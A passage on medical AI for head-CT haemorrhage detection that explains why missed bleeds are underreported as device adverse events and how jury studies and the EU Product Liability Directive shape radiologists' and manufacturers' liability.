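Suppose the AI finds no haemorrhage on a head CT, the radiologist agrees, and the patient returns a week later with a larger bleed. The hospital may well record this as a radiologist's error. It becomes a device report only if someone reviews the first scan, sees that the bleed was visible, finds out what the AI returned, and decides that the AI contributed to the error.

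Each of those steps can fail. The hospital may not have kept the AI's result, and staff may not think of the software as a medical device or know where to report a problem with it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists similar reasons why people underreport problems with medical devices in general: they don't recognise the link with the device, don't know how to report the problem, or work in places where reporting is unusual.

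A missed bleed may also not count as a malfunction. If the labelling gives a sensitivity of 90%, the manufacturer has already disclosed that the software misses one bleed in ten, and one more miss is consistent with the label. The manufacturer also instructs radiologists on the label to read every scan, so it can argue that the final mistake was the radiologist's. But American reporting rules cover deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, including through user error, so a radiologist's signature doesn't by itself remove the duty to report.

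Individual reports would be a poor way to detect a decline in a detector's sensitivity, even if staff filed them conscientiously. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 head scans a year, and 500 show bleeding. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses 50 of these. If the radiologists overlook a fifth of those 50, 10 patients leave with a wrong report. If the detector's sensitivity falls to 70% and the radiologists still overlook a fifth of the cases it misses, the number rises to 30. This is a serious deterioration, but no individual report would reveal it because each of the 30 cases looks like one of the original 10.

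### Liability for overruling or following the AI

Lawsuits give radiologists a reason to take the AI's positive results seriously, even when they doubt those results. In *Just because you're paranoid doesn't mean they won't side with the plaintiff*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2024) asked American adults to act as jurors in a patient's hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

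About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, which was not clearly different from the 56% who did when no AI was involved. The results for lung cancer followed the same pattern. Telling participants that many of the AI's positive results are false made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled a correct positive result, at least in the bleed case.

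This gives radiologists an incentive to act on marks they don't believe, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. They have no matching incentive to search harder for findings the AI missed, because missing something the AI also missed doesn't seem to make them look worse. Fear of lawsuits could therefore increase false alarms without reducing the misses that clinician review is supposed to catch.

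It may also discourage good record-keeping, because the log of first and final decisions described earlier would give a patient's lawyer a list of every time a radiologist overruled the AI. A hospital that keeps such a log should also record the AI's false-positive rate, since the rate seems to matter to jurors.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge the drug dose a doctor chose after receiving AI advice. If the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable. If it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice had no similar effect. Diagnosis differs from dosing because a given scan may have no standard answer.

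In both studies, individuals judged short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many claims settle before trial, so the percentages aren't a forecast of verdicts.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will make claims against manufacturers easier. It treats software as a product and can hold the manufacturer liable for a defect that an update introduces. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume one, provided the patient shows it is likely. A patient whose haemorrhage was missed by both the AI and the radiologist would still need evidence of what the AI returned, but the AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, after which they could delete them.
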